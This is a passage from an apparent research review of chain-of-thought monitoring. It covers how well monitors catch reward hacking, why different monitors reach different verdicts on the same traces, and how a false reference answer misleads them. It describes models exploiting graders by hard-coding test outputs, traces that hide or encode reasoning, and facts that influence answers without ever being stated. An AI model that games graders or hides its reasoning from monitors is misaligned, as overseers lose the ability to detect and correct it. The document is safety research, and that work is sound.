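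So does one of Anwar and colleagues' own results. They had a small Llama model check 1,000 saved answers to maths problems, half of which exploited a flaw in the grader. With the original instructions, it wrongly flagged 53.1% of the answers that did not exploit the flaw. With rewritten instructions, it flagged 13.4% of them. The traces and the monitor's weights were the same both times. (The improvement is probably somewhat flattering. The researchers tuned the instructions on these same answers, and a monitor told to demand clear evidence may also miss more real exploits. The new instructions also described the flaw, which could have improved the monitor's forecasts as well as its judgement.)

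In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar and colleagues treat missing information as a separate failure from illegible traces and from monitors that misjudge clear traces. They consider missing information a particularly acute problem.

### A model that reads its own traces

If the monitor uses the model's own output probabilities as its forecast, the information gap is zero by definition. The model that wrote "plover" goes on to output the matching bit, whatever the word means to an outsider, and a copy of the model with the same prompt and trace will do the same. Anwar and colleagues use this to explain a 2025 experiment by Stickland and Korbak, in which a model trained to hide its reasoning was its own best monitor.

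This result holds only if the copy continues from the trace in the same context. A copy that receives the trace as quoted text, along with instructions to look for cheating, is in a different context and may forecast differently. Even a perfect forecast does not reduce the elicitation error.

That error may grow when a model judges its own work. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, asked ten models to rate the same actions in different positions in a conversation. The models were more lenient when the conversation presented the action as their own earlier output than when a user presented it in a fresh conversation. In a test with code patches, models in fresh conversations rated a randomly chosen working patch above a randomly chosen broken one 99% of the time. This fell to 89% when the model rated a patch in the same response in which it wrote it. In another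 setting, the bias made monitors five times as likely to approve a patch that followed malicious instructions planted in the code. Simply telling a model that it was the author had little effect.

Khullar and colleagues tested judgements of actions, not of traces, but judging outputs is what *v* does in the theory. Because *q* and *v* are separate, different models can supply them. A developer could let the model continue from its trace several times without carrying out the resulting actions, then have a different model, or the same one in a fresh conversation, judge those actions.

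### What training did to the traces

Anwar and colleagues also trained models with about 7 billion parameters on three tasks whose graders left room for reward hacking. One task was to write Python functions that passed two visible tests, while the researchers held back a third. Another was to solve hard maths problems. The last was to translate mathematical statements into Lean, a formal language, with a grader that checked only whether the result compiled. The monitor was a small Qwen model that read the prompt and the trace.

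Some models received only the grader's reward. Others also earned a reward when the monitor did not flag them. A third group received both rewards and an *information reward*, which estimates *I*(*O*; *Z* | *X*) without labels for misbehaviour. For each prompt, the model makes 16 attempts. The information reward compares how likely an output is after its own trace with how likely it is, on average, after all 16 traces. If the output is equally likely after any of them, its own trace has added nothing and the reward is zero.

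The table below shows the results at the end of training. An automated judge scored legibility and coverage from 0 to 4. The last column gives the calculated accuracy of a monitor that never flags anything.

| Task | Rewards | Legibility | Coverage | Runs that exploit the grader | Monitor accuracy | Accuracy of flagging nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | Grader | 4.00 | 0.81 | 96% | 92% | 4% |
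| Python | Grader, monitor | 4.00 | 1.67 | 72% | 28% | 28% |
| Python | Grader, monitor, information | 3.99 | 2.60 | 12% | 89% | 88% |
| Maths | Grader | 3.97 | 2.13 | 99% | 32% | 1% |
| Maths | Grader, monitor | 3.95 | 3.27 | 97% | 6% | 3% |
| Maths | Grader, monitor, information | 3.95 | 3.33 | 1% | 94% | 99% |
| Lean | Grader | 4.00 | 0.98 | 85% | 16% | 15% |
| Lean | Grader, monitor | 4.00 | 0.97 | 98% | 1% | 2% |
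| Lean | Grader, monitor, information | 4.00 | 2.47 | 26% | 51% | 74% |

Legibility stayed almost perfect throughout, while coverage fell as low as 0.81. These traces were easy to read but often left out most of the reasoning, so a developer who tracked only legibility would not have noticed the omissions.

Low coverage did not always prevent detection, however. The Python models with a coverage of 0.81 had a monitor accuracy of 92%. One of their traces is a single sentence saying that there are only two cases to handle, so the results can be hard-coded. It says almost nothing about how the code will look, but it gives the monitor everything it needs. (Even so, flagging every run would have scored 96%.)

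Monitor accuracy is hard to interpret because it also depends on how often the models exploit the grader. On the maths task, accuracy rose from 6% to 94% with the information reward, although coverage hardly changed. A monitor that never flagged anything would have gone from 3% to 99%, because the models had almost stopped exploiting the grader, so the rise is not good evidence of a large gain in monitorability. When accuracy was 6%, 97% of runs contained exploits and the monitor can have caught at most about 7% of them, but by the time it reached 94%, only 1% of runs contained exploits and the monitor may have caught all of them or none.

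The information reward clearly improved the models' behaviour and substantially raised coverage for Python and Lean, but these accuracies don't establish that it made the remaining exploits easier to catch. *Monitorability Is Trainable* provides better evidence because it reports the two kinds of error separately. Anwar and colleagues took a Python model whose exploits a fixed monitor almost never caught and trained it further with a version of the information reward. The share of exploits caught rose from 1.4% to 37.4%, while false alarms rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. Since the monitor did not change, the gain came from the model, though the monitor still missed most exploits.

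A model could earn the information reward by copying its answer into the trace. On the Lean task, 53% of the traces contained the complete output. But when Anwar and colleagues deleted all the copied passages, monitor accuracy changed by at most 1.54 percentage points on any of the three tasks.

A more basic weakness is that the reward measures how informative the trace is to the model that wrote it. The two-bit model would earn the same reward for "plover" as for a plain 1. In one run on simple equations, the information estimate was the highest of all, but the monitor could not decode the traces. However, that model also became very bad at solving the equations. Anwar and colleagues suggest calculating the reward with another model's probabilities, which would penalise a private code, but leave this to future work.

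### Targets that the output does not settle

The theory assumes that the prompt and the output determine whether the target is present. This holds for outcomes, such as a special case in the code, but not for many questions about influence or process. For example, two runs may end in identical functions and messages even though the model considered telling the user about test 14 in only one of them. No judge could identify that run from the outputs alone.

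For a target like this, the term *I*(*Y*; *Z* | *O*, *X*), which was zero in the proof of the identity, can be positive. The trace can then be informative about the target without containing any information about the output. For example, if a model always sends the message "Done", its trace can't reveal anything about the output, because the output never varies, but it may show plainly whether the model considered reporting a fault.

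Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that their setup may not fit properties of the computation or of the model itself, such as whether the model is aware of its situation. The bound on uplift still holds, because its proof doesn't depend on the output. But the split into information gap and elicitation error fails, because it assumes that a monitor only has to predict the output and judge it correctly.

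### Information that a limited reader can use

Mutual information also ignores how hard a trace is to decode. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, illustrate the problem with encrypted messages. Someone with unlimited computing power could recover the original text of a message encrypted with a scheme such as RSA. By the usual definition, the encrypted version is therefore as informative about the sender's plans as the original, even though it is close to worthless to any real reader.

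Their alternative starts with a family *V* of predictors, which represents everything the reader can do. *Usable information* is the difference between the average surprise of the best predictor of the target in *V* without the message and that of the best predictor in *V* with it. If *V* contains every possible predictor, this is ordinary mutual information. With a more limited family, an encrypted message may contain almost no usable information, and decrypting it creates some, whereas no processing of a message can increase ordinary mutual information.

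For readers who can't tell which bird stands for which bit, the coded trace contains 0 nats of usable information about the first bit, instead of 0.693. But usable information is defined by the best member of the family for the data at hand. If the family includes readers that can learn from labelled examples, one of them will match "plover" to 1, and the usable information is 0.693 nats again.

*A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) extends usable information to other measures of success. When the measure is accuracy, usable information is the accuracy that the best reader in the family gains from the trace, which amounts to uplift for limited readers. In the paper's example, a French text may contain a lot of information but be useless to readers who know only English.

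This also explains why reading the trace can help even when the output is enough to determine whether the behaviour occurred. An ideal reader would do at least as well with the output, but a limited reader may miss one special case in several hundred lines of code and still immediately understand "I'll just return 31 for that input" in the trace. Anwar and colleagues prove that a trace monitor outperforms an output monitor if the trace contains enough extra usable information to outweigh the remaining errors of both monitors.

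Usable information is also easier to estimate than mutual information, which is hard to estimate for anything as complex as text. Xu and colleagues prove that samples give a reliable estimate of usable information if the family of predictors isn't too complex.

In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave weak language models growing portions of traces from 12 reasoning models and recorded how often the weak models then reached the right answer. GPT-OSS-120B, the most accurate of the 12, ranked second to last for the usefulness of its traces. Changing the weak reader made little difference to the ranking, as the rankings from two different readers had a correlation of 0.90. This supports treating monitorability as a property of the traces, at least when comparing models, since readers of similar ability may agree on which models'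 traces are more useful even if they benefit by different amounts.

How much a reader benefits from a trace can depend heavily on what it already knows. *Reasoning that Travels* (2026) reports that the receiving model's competence mattered more on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, while the partial answers in the trace played a larger part on logic puzzles. Both studies measure how much a trace helps a reader find correct answers, not how much it helps a reader catch misbehaviour. Roytburg and colleagues did check whether their measure predicts how well weak monitors can verify a trace. It was somewhat useful for mathematics and logic, and less useful for traces that depend on facts.

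## Do different monitors reach the same verdict on the same traces?

Roytburg and colleagues compared two weak readers' rankings of models by how useful their traces were, and found that the rankings agreed closely. But those readers used the traces to answer questions, whereas a monitor has to judge them. Two other studies from 2026 compared different readers' verdicts on the same set of traces.

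### Three classifiers and 10,276 traces

Researchers often test whether a reasoning model admits to taking a hint. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, they check whether its trace acknowledges the hint. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, used 10,276 traces in which the model had switched to the hinted answer. They came from a test of this kind covering twelve open-weight models, 498 questions and five types of hint.

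Three classifiers judged all the traces. The simplest checks each trace against 38 text patterns, such as "the professor suggested", and counts the hint as acknowledged if any pattern matches. A two-stage pipeline applies the same patterns first, then sends traces that match none of them to a panel of three language models, which decides by majority vote. The third is Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, which judges alone whether the hint served as a reason for the answer.

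The patterns found an acknowledgement in 74.4% of the traces, the pipeline in 82.6% and Sonnet in 69.7%. Papers tend to report a figure like this as the faithfulness of the model. For DeepSeek-R1, the pipeline's figure was 94.8% and Sonnet's was 74.8%, while Chen, Benton and colleagues reported 39% in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Chen's team used different prompts and a different version of the model, so the choice of classifier can't account for all of that difference. But the pipeline and Sonnet judged the same traces, so the 20-point gap between them comes from the classifiers.

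The pipeline and Sonnet disagreed more on some types of hint than on others. A sycophancy hint attributes the answer to someone like a professor, and a consistency hint tells the model that it gave this answer before. The other hints place the answer in data attached to the question, in grading code, or in information the model shouldn't have.

| Type of hint | Traces | Acknowledged, by the pipeline | Acknowledged, by Sonnet | Same verdict | Kappa |
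|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% | 56.5% | 0.06 |
| Consistency | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% | 50.9% | 0.11 |
| Unethical information | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% | 82.3% | 0.35 |
| Metadata | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% | 70.7% | 0.36 |
| Grading code | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% | 80.8% | 0.42 |

(The table leaves out the text patterns because Young's figures for them by type of hint average about 82%, which doesn't fit the overall 74.4%.)

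*Cohen's kappa* measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no more agreement than chance. On sycophancy hints, the two classifiers gave the same verdict 56.5% of the time. They would have agreed 53.7% of the time if each had assigned yes and no at random in its actual proportions. Kappa is the gain over chance divided by the largest possible gain, (0.565 − 0.537)/(1 − 0.537), or about 0.06.

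Kappa is very low here because the pipeline found an acknowledgement in nearly every sycophancy trace, and a classifier that labels every trace positive has a kappa of exactly 0 with any other classifier. As a result, the pipeline alone found an acknowledgement in 883 traces, while Sonnet alone found one in 2.

Classifiers can also produce similar overall rates while disagreeing on many individual traces. For hints in grading code, the totals differ by only 2.9 percentage points, yet the classifiers gave opposite verdicts on 543 of the 2,829 traces, almost one in five. The pipeline alone gave a positive verdict on 313 of them and Sonnet alone on 230, so most of the differences cancelled out in the totals, though they would still matter to a developer who had to act on individual traces.

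### Mention or dependence

Young attributes most of the disagreement to what each classifier counts as acknowledgment. In one common pattern, a trace mentions that the professor suggested answer B, then gives a chemical analysis that also arrives at B. The text patterns match the mention of the professor, so the pipeline counts the hint as acknowledged. Sonnet does not, because the trace presents B as the result of the model's own analysis. Young calls what the patterns detect *mention* and what Sonnet looks for *dependence*, and considers both readings defensible.

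For metadata hints, by contrast, Sonnet found more acknowledgements than the pipeline did. In one trace, the model wrote that an answer fits "the expected format". No pattern matches this phrase, but Sonnet took it as an indirect reference to the hint.

So the study changes the target and the monitor at the same time. A list of patterns is a much cruder monitor than Sonnet, but it is also used to detect something different, and the rates alone don't show how much each difference contributes. To find out, someone would have to test several monitors on the same target or one monitor on both targets.

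The step from the patterns to the full pipeline is the closest the data come to changing only the monitor. Adding the panel raised the rate for Nemotron-Nano-9B, a small model, from 37.5% to 67.4%, but for Qwen3.5-27B only from 97.5% to 98.9%. Presumably Qwen usually referred to the hint in phrases that the patterns cover, and Nemotron often did not. Even this comparison doesn't isolate the change of monitor, because the panel may have applied a looser or stricter standard than the patterns, and it saw at most 4,000 characters of each trace.

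The classifier with the highest rate is also not necessarily the best monitor. If the target is being swayed by a hint, it is present in nearly all 10,276 cases, because the model switched to the hinted answer in every one (a few switches may have been coincidences). Each rate is therefore roughly a sensitivity. Specificity cannot be calculated, because there are no cases of a model resisting the hint. A pattern that matches "the professor suggested" would also match a trace that goes on to explain why the professor is wrong.

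For the same target, Sonnet's verdict on the chemistry trace is a miss, because the model changed its answer to B after seeing the hint. The verdict is reasonable as a judgement about whether the trace admits to relying on the hint. Young had no human labels to settle which classifier was right, and doesn't claim that any of them was.

### Eight monitors with the same instructions

In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) asked every monitor whether a physics solution contained a false step and, if so, which false step came first. They targeted ordinary mistakes because models rarely misbehave on demand, and planted misbehaviour may not resemble real misbehaviour. They were most interested in solutions that reach the right answer through a flawed argument, much as the rigged shipping function passes all twenty tests.

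The questions come from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of 2,500 very hard problems. The researchers removed those that needed an image, could be guessed from a list of options or took no real reasoning, along with some that were badly posed, which left 79 physics questions. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered every question in numbered steps, giving 237 solutions. The models wrote these steps as their reply to the prompt, so in Li and colleagues' terms the text is closer to a final explanation than to a raw trace. It is probably tidier and easier to check than the reasoning that came before it.

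Each solution has a label for whether its answer is correct and another for its first false step. An incorrect equation counts as false even if the model later repairs it, while trying an approach and dropping it does not count. Physicists labelled 174 of the solutions. Separately, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 debated all 237. The lead author then settled the differences without seeing which side had proposed which label. The final labels are:

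- 130 solutions with a correct answer and no false step
- 83 with a wrong answer
- 24 with a correct answer and a false step somewhere in the reasoning

The physicists' labels matched the AI debate's on whether the answer was correct for 95.6% of the solutions that both had labelled, and on whether there was an error for 79.3%. When both labels identified a step where the reasoning first went wrong, it was the same step 51.4% of the time, compared with 15.1% expected by chance. The labels are therefore reliable on answers but much less reliable on the location of the first error.

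Eight models then acted as monitors. In the basic condition, a monitor saw the question and the solution but no reference answer. The monitors had to catch 107 flawed solutions without flagging 130 sound ones.

| Monitor | Sensitivity | Specificity | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.972 | 0.078 | 0.525 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.676 | 0.380 | 0.528 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.343 | 0.736 | 0.540 |
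| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.648 | 0.543 | 0.595 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.426 | 0.837 | 0.632 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.389 | 0.899 | 0.644 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.769 | 0.822 | 0.795 |
| Fable 5 | 0.726 | 0.961 | 0.844 |

The text, the target and the instructions are the same in every row. With DeepSeek V4 Flash as the monitor, errors in these solutions are barely detectable. With Anthropic's Fable 5, a developer would find about three quarters of the flawed solutions and wrongly flag about one sound solution in 25. This is much cleaner evidence than Young's that the choice of monitor matters, because nothing else has changed. (It is not a fair ranking of the models themselves. To save money, the researchers ran Kimi K3 with little time to think.)

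Missing information can't explain these differences, because the target is a false statement in the solution itself and every monitor was given the relevant text. A perfect judge of physics would score 1.0 if the labels were all correct. The shortfall resembles what Anwar and colleagues call elicitation error, although their theory concerns properties of the output, not of the trace.

Monitors with similar balanced accuracy could make different mistakes. Qwen2.5-72B missed about two thirds of the flawed solutions, while DeepSeek V4 Flash flagged 94.5% of everything it read. Replacing one with the other would hardly change balanced accuracy, but it would change the work of whoever reviews the flags.

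Gemini 3.1 Pro had written a third of the solutions it monitored. It read them in fresh prompts, which should limit the self-attribution bias that Khullar and colleagues measured. Yeadon and colleagues found no significant difference between how often it caught errors in its own solutions and in the others, but with so few cases they could only have detected a difference of about 20 percentage points or more.

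### What a reference answer adds

Benchmarks usually come with correct answers, so it is natural to give them to the monitor. Mean balanced accuracy rose from 0.637 to 0.712 when Yeadon and colleagues supplied the answer and called it unverified, and to 0.796 when they described the same answer as known to be correct. Compared with giving no answer, describing it as correct raised mean sensitivity from 0.619 to 0.836 and mean specificity from 0.655 to 0.757.

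Almost all of the gain in catching errors came from solutions with a wrong answer. The share of these that the monitors flagged rose by an average of 29.9 percentage points, and every monitor flagged at least 85.5% when given the correct answer. Qwen3-32B caught 96.2%, nearly as many as Fable 5's 98.8%, though it had been close to chance without the answer. A monitor can catch these errors without following the physics, because a mismatch between the two final answers is enough to show that the solution has an error somewhere.

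This comparison is no help when the answer is right but the reasoning is flawed. For those 24 solutions, the share that the monitors flagged fell by 8.3 percentage points when they had the reference answer (95% interval from a fall of 19.6 points to a rise of 3.0). This doesn't establish that the reference answer made things worse, but there is no sign that it helped. The instructions had warned that a correct answer can follow from a false step.

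The higher average could be misleading, because a program could score well without reading the reasoning at all. If it flagged a solution whenever the answer differed from the reference, it would catch 83 of the 107 flawed solutions and raise no false alarms, for a balanced accuracy of 0.888. That is higher than the monitors' average with the correct answer, and even than Fable 5's score without it. But the program would miss all 24 flawed solutions whose answers match the reference, where a monitor has to check the argument.

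Yeadon and colleagues also compared each monitor's verdicts before and after it was given the correct answer. With the answer, the monitors flagged 93.8% of the wrong-answer solutions they had originally passed, but only 18.0% of the solutions they had passed that reached the right answer through flawed reasoning. Seeing that an answer was correct also led monitors to withdraw some flags they should have kept.

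The reference answer did give monitors some help with the reasoning, however. With it, they named exactly the right step in 37.9% of flawed solutions, up from 26.1%, and the improvement remained after a correction for lucky guesses. But the share of flags that fell after the true first error also rose, from 20.9% to 34.7%. This would make sense if the monitors were working backwards from the final answer, though the researchers note that their design doesn't prove it.

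The 24 flawed solutions with correct answers are the weakest part of the evidence, because there are so few of them and because the argument for the correct answer failed in only two. Of the other errors, eight were ones that the model later repaired or made while exploring an approach, seven were in side remarks that the answer didn't need, and seven were slips in calculation that happened not to affect the result.

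In one of those two, the model had to say whether fitting a mute to a violin's bridge would raise or lower a resonance frequency. It answered "down" because it expected the amplitude to decrease, which is a different quantity. The answer was still right, because the mute's extra mass does lower the frequency. Overlooking a harmless slip in arithmetic isn't the kind of monitor failure a safety team would worry about, and two cases like this are too few to measure how often monitors miss serious errors.

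The labels for this group are also less certain than the rest. The lead author had to decide 16 of the 24, and the correct answers were available during labelling, which may have made subtle errors in these solutions easier to overlook.

Yeadon and colleagues also showed monitors the solutions one step at a time, with later steps hidden, which is how a monitor would have to work to stop a model before it acted. Mean balanced accuracy fell from 0.637 to 0.614, and the share of errors the monitors located exactly fell from 26.1% to 19.6%. Part of this decline comes from the procedure, which counted a solution as flagged if the monitor objected to any step, so longer solutions had more chances of a false alarm.

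What a monitor sees may also matter more for some monitors than for others. Yeadon and colleagues describe *How Much Does a Reasoning Summary Reveal?* (Algaba, Carlon and colleagues, 2026), in which readers had to predict whether a model's answer was correct. How much a summary or trace added to their predictions changed substantially with the strength of the reader and with whether it could see the prompt. Such predictions may partly reflect the difficulty of the question, since a reader who sees a very hard problem can guess that the answer is wrong without following the reasoning. Yeadon and colleagues give this as one reason for keeping each solution fixed while varying the reference answer.

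### Swapping the reference answer

The solutions with wrong answers might differ from those with right answers in other ways, such as having more obvious errors. To control for this, Yeadon and colleagues kept the solutions the same and lied to seven of the eight monitors about the correct answer.

For 82 solutions with a wrong answer, the monitor's prompt presented that answer as known to be correct. The monitors flagged these solutions 65.9 percentage points less often than when they had the true answer, and 38.9 points less often than when they had no answer. For 50 sound solutions, the prompt presented another model's wrong answer to the same question as correct, and the flag rate rose by 58.0 points.

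| Monitor | Flawed solutions: false answer instead of the true one | Flawed solutions: false answer instead of none | Sound solutions: false answer instead of the true one |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −19.5 | −18.3 | +20.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | −56.1 | −23.2 | +45.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | −74.4 | −24.4 | +72.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −81.5 | −58.5 | +66.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | −79.3 | −26.8 | +72.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −72.0 | −57.3 | +63.3 |
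| Fable 5 | −78.7 | −64.1 | +65.8 |

The figures are changes in the share of solutions flagged, in percentage points. The false answer affected how the monitors judged the reasoning as well as their overall verdicts. In 177 cases, a monitor without a reference answer had identified the exact false step. The monitors passed only 2 of these solutions when they had the true answer, but 98 (55.4%) when they had the matching false answer.

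A monitor that accepted the false answer had to treat the sound solutions as wrong. In 82.9% of the newly flagged cases, it placed the supposed error in the middle of the solution rather than in the conclusion. A reader might well take an objection to a specific line of physics as evidence that the monitor had checked the derivation.

The false reference answer misled even the monitors that were best at finding errors on their own. Fable 5 flagged 83.3% of the wrong-answer solutions without a reference answer but only 19.2% with the false one, and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 84.1% to 26.8%. With the false answer, both flagged fewer solutions than any other monitor had flagged without a reference answer.

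The study doesn't establish why, but it's probably in part because trusting a reference answer is usually sensible. Among these 237 solutions, all 83 with a wrong answer contain an error, compared with 24 of the 154 (about 16%) with a correct answer. A monitor that relies on the reference answer should therefore be much less likely to flag a solution that matches it. Being better at physics doesn't stop a monitor from using this evidence, because the prompt says that the answer is known to be correct. The strongest monitors also had the most correct flags to lose. Yeadon and colleagues accept that relying on the answer is not necessarily irrational.

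This defence is limited because the monitors had to look for false steps, not wrong answers, and a false equation is still false when the final answer is right. A monitor that had found the faulty step could reasonably become less confident in its physics after learning that the answer was correct, but it should not have treated the answer as proof that the step was sound. Greater ability seems to have helped only with true answers. In the test where monitors revised their verdicts, those that had been more accurate without an answer were generally better at keeping correct flags and dropping mistaken ones.

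False reference answers also occur without deception. The researchers reviewed 99 physics questions from the benchmark and judged 16 of the official answers incorrect or physically defective. If a model reproduces one of these answers, a monitor given the official answer is in the same position as the monitors in the swap.

The swap shows that a monitor's verdict on a fixed piece of reasoning can depend heavily on one line of its prompt. The size of the effect may be different for deliberate sabotage, because the models in this study made ordinary mistakes and had no training in evading a monitor.

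### Can a change of monitor reorder the models?

Young found that different monitors can rank the same models differently on hint acknowledgement, so the choice of monitor can affect a comparison between models. Of the twelve models, Qwen3.5-27B ranks first under the pipeline, with an acknowledgement rate of 98.9%, but seventh under Sonnet, with 68.3%. OLMo-3.1-32B ranks ninth under the pipeline and third under Sonnet.

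Across the twelve models, the two rankings have a correlation of 0.67, with a 95% interval from 0.16 to 0.90. Most of the changes in rank are in the middle of the list. The weak readers in Roytburg and colleagues' study agreed more closely, but they were all doing the same task. The pipeline and Sonnet were doing different tasks, so some of the reversals in Young's data probably come from the difference between mention and dependence.

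Yeadon and colleagues avoided that problem but did not rank the three models that wrote the solutions. In their results, the best and worst monitors without a reference answer are 0.319 apart in balanced accuracy, twice the average gain of 0.159 from supplying the correct answer. Several of the stronger monitors did better without the answer than weaker ones did with it. The choice of monitor clearly changes how monitorable a set of traces appears to be, but it is less certain whether it can also reverse the order of two models when every monitor has the same question to answer.

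## How does the choice of target change the result?

A developer who has chosen a monitor must still specify what it should look for. Targets can concern influence, process or outcome, and a trace may be enough to judge one but not another. Suppose the user in the shipping task mentions that she is showing the function to her manager at noon, and the model writes: "Three weight bands, so find the band first, then add the surcharge. Test 14 wants 31, bands give 30. Return 31 for that input."

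A monitor can tell from this trace that the code will contain a special case, which is an outcome. It can also tell that the model found the weight band before adding the surcharge, which is part of the process. The monitor can't tell whether the model cheated because of the noon meeting, since the trace doesn't mention the meeting and the model may have cheated for another reason.

Researchers also have to establish the truth differently for each kind of target. For an outcome, they can inspect the code. For a process, *The First Few Tokens Matter* (Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis, 2026) uses physics questions that come with lists of the theorems behind each known solution. The monitor succeeds if it finds one complete solution path in the trace of a correct answer. This test measures only sensitivity, because a model with a wrong answer may still have tried the right theorems. For an influence,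 researchers have to run the task many times with and without the suspected cause.

### The argument from necessity

Emmons, Jenner and colleagues argued in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025) that monitors had failed where a model could reach its answer without a trace and wrote one afterwards to justify the answer. They also argued that traces become monitorable when a task requires them.

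Bürger and colleagues reply that a model may need its trace to reach the answer without needing it to process the target. Their example is a model that diagnoses a patient from laboratory values and personal details. It may have to write out a conversion of the laboratory values into familiar units. Once that is done, it may be able to take the patient's age into account in a single *forward pass*, which is one run through the network's layers and produces one token. The diagnosis required a trace, but the influence of age never had to appear in it. (This is a practical case of Anwar and colleagues' proof that information about the output need not include information about the target.)

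Bürger and colleagues therefore replace the yes-or-no question with four levels of necessity:

| Level | What it requires | An example from the shipping task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing: the model might have reached the answer without a trace | The tariff is simple, and so is returning 31 for one input |
| 1 | The model needs the trace to reach its answer | The tariff takes pages of working, but the special case takes no thought |
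| 2 | The model needs the trace to process the target | A pull towards cheating affects many steps of the working, but no passage is about cheating |
| 3.*m* | Processing the target takes at least *m* consecutive forward passes devoted mainly to it | The cheat itself needs a long plan |

A case at any level also meets the requirements of all lower levels. At Level 2, the target can still act through small influences spread over many steps, none of which has to produce a sentence in the trace. Level 3.*m* excludes that, but a model could still write unrelated words while it plans the cheat.

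Bürger and colleagues hypothesise that traces become monitorable when *m* is large enough, provided that training has not put direct pressure on the trace, the reasoning is legible, and the model has little control over what it writes. They think Emmons, Jenner and colleagues very likely tested Level 3.*m*, which would explain why those experiments found almost perfect monitorability.

### How to score an unseen influence

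To test the lower levels, Bürger and colleagues needed to know how often a fact in the prompt had influenced the answer. They used a score from Guan and colleagues' *Monitoring Monitorability* and stated the score's assumptions.

Suppose the model rigs the function in 50 of 100 runs when the user mentions her noon meeting, and in 30 of 100 runs when she doesn't. If the model cheats for other reasons no more often when she mentions the meeting than when she doesn't, those reasons account for at most 30 of the 50 rigged runs. The meeting must have contributed to at least the other 20. With *p*₁ for the rate of cheating with the remark and *p*₀ for the rate without it, the minimum share of rigged runs that the remark influenced is

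*R* = (*p*₁ − *p*₀) / *p*₁ = (0.5 − 0.3) / 0.5 = 0.4

Epidemiologists call this quantity the excess fraction. A judge then reads the traces of the 50 rigged runs and finds that 5 of them give the meeting as a reason, a rate of 0.1. If the traces stated the influence whenever it occurred, this rate would be at least 0.4. The score is the stated rate divided by the minimum share, with a ceiling of 1:

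score = min(1, 0.1 / 0.4) = 0.25

The score can be too high because *R* is only a minimum. The meeting may have contributed to all 50 rigged runs, including the 30 that other reasons could have produced. In that case, the influence was stated in the traces a tenth of the time, not a quarter.

No trace can list everything that affected an answer, so Bürger and colleagues ask only that it state the *key* factors. The score therefore also depends on what counts as key. They assume that a fact is key if it systematically shifts how often the model gives an answer by more than a tiny amount, and they require a shift of more than 8 percentage points. They acknowledge that a fact could cause such a shift by tipping many close decisions without being a key factor in any of them.

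None of this can show whether the meeting influenced a particular run. Repeating the run without the remark can't show it either, because the model picks its words partly at random, so whether it cheats can change by chance. Fixing the random seed doesn't solve this, because removing a sentence slightly changes the probabilities of later words, and after one different word the two runs can diverge. Two runs with identical traces could even get opposite labels if only one of them stopped cheating when repeated without the remark.

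For the same reason, nobody can identify runs that the remark definitely did not influence, so the score has no counterpart to specificity. A model that cited every fact in the prompt as a reason would get a perfect score.

### Diagnoses with an unstated cause

Bürger and colleagues looked for tasks that models could rarely solve by guessing or without a trace. They chose three: identifying one of 10 thyroid conditions from 22 facts about a patient, identifying one of 48 illnesses from a medical interview, and working out which of 14 Olympic sports an athlete competed in. The target answer was always the correct one. For each fact, they compared the model's answers with and without the sentence that contained it.

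They ran up to 2,000 traces for each version of a prompt, in two batches. One batch determined whether a fact had a large enough effect, and the other supplied the score. With a single batch, they would have tended to select facts whose effects looked large by luck, making the scores too low. Their language-model judge ignored simple repetition of a fact, because models often begin by restating everything they know about the patient.

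For Level 1, the researchers kept only cases in which the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct answer when it had to answer immediately. On the thyroid task, Qwen3-8B almost never stated the influence of the patient's sex or of a record entry called "query on thyroxine". In the cases where each fact had a large enough effect, sex influenced an average of at least 19% of correct responses, and the thyroxine entry at least 24%. In the medical interviews, the model also seldom stated the influence of sex and age.

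The model had no correct answer to justify before it wrote the trace, so post-hoc justification can't explain these results. But the two facts might still have acted only at the end, when the model turned its reasoning into a diagnosis. To check this, Bürger and colleagues took traces written without the relevant fact and found the earliest point at which the model had settled on an answer. They kept the words and internal state of the reasoning fixed up to that point, added the fact to the prompt and had the model answer at once. This produced only about 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine entry, so most of the influence must have passed through the reasoning. That puts these failures at Level 2 or above.

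The researchers don't know how this happened. The facts may have biased many steps slightly, or the model may have reasoned about them internally without writing it down. The model may also have used the facts implicitly. For example, normal laboratory ranges can differ between men and women, so a monitor with medical knowledge might infer the influence of sex from the range the model applied. The judge looked for explicit use of a fact, so the trace may still have contained clues that it didn't report.

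Better readers may not always help. *When Reading the Chain of Thought Falls Short* introduces nine trace-analysis tasks for cases in which the trace omits or misrepresents what drove the behaviour. Human reviewers and leading language models with optimised instructions often did no better than chance on these tasks.

### Making the influence harder to process

If monitorability depends on whether the target behaviour requires reasoning, an influence should be easier to detect when the model has to reason to act on it. Duzan and Cooper Stickland (2026) tested this with seven reasoning models in *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*. They gave each model everyday choices, such as which flight to book, and added a detail that pushed against its usual choice.

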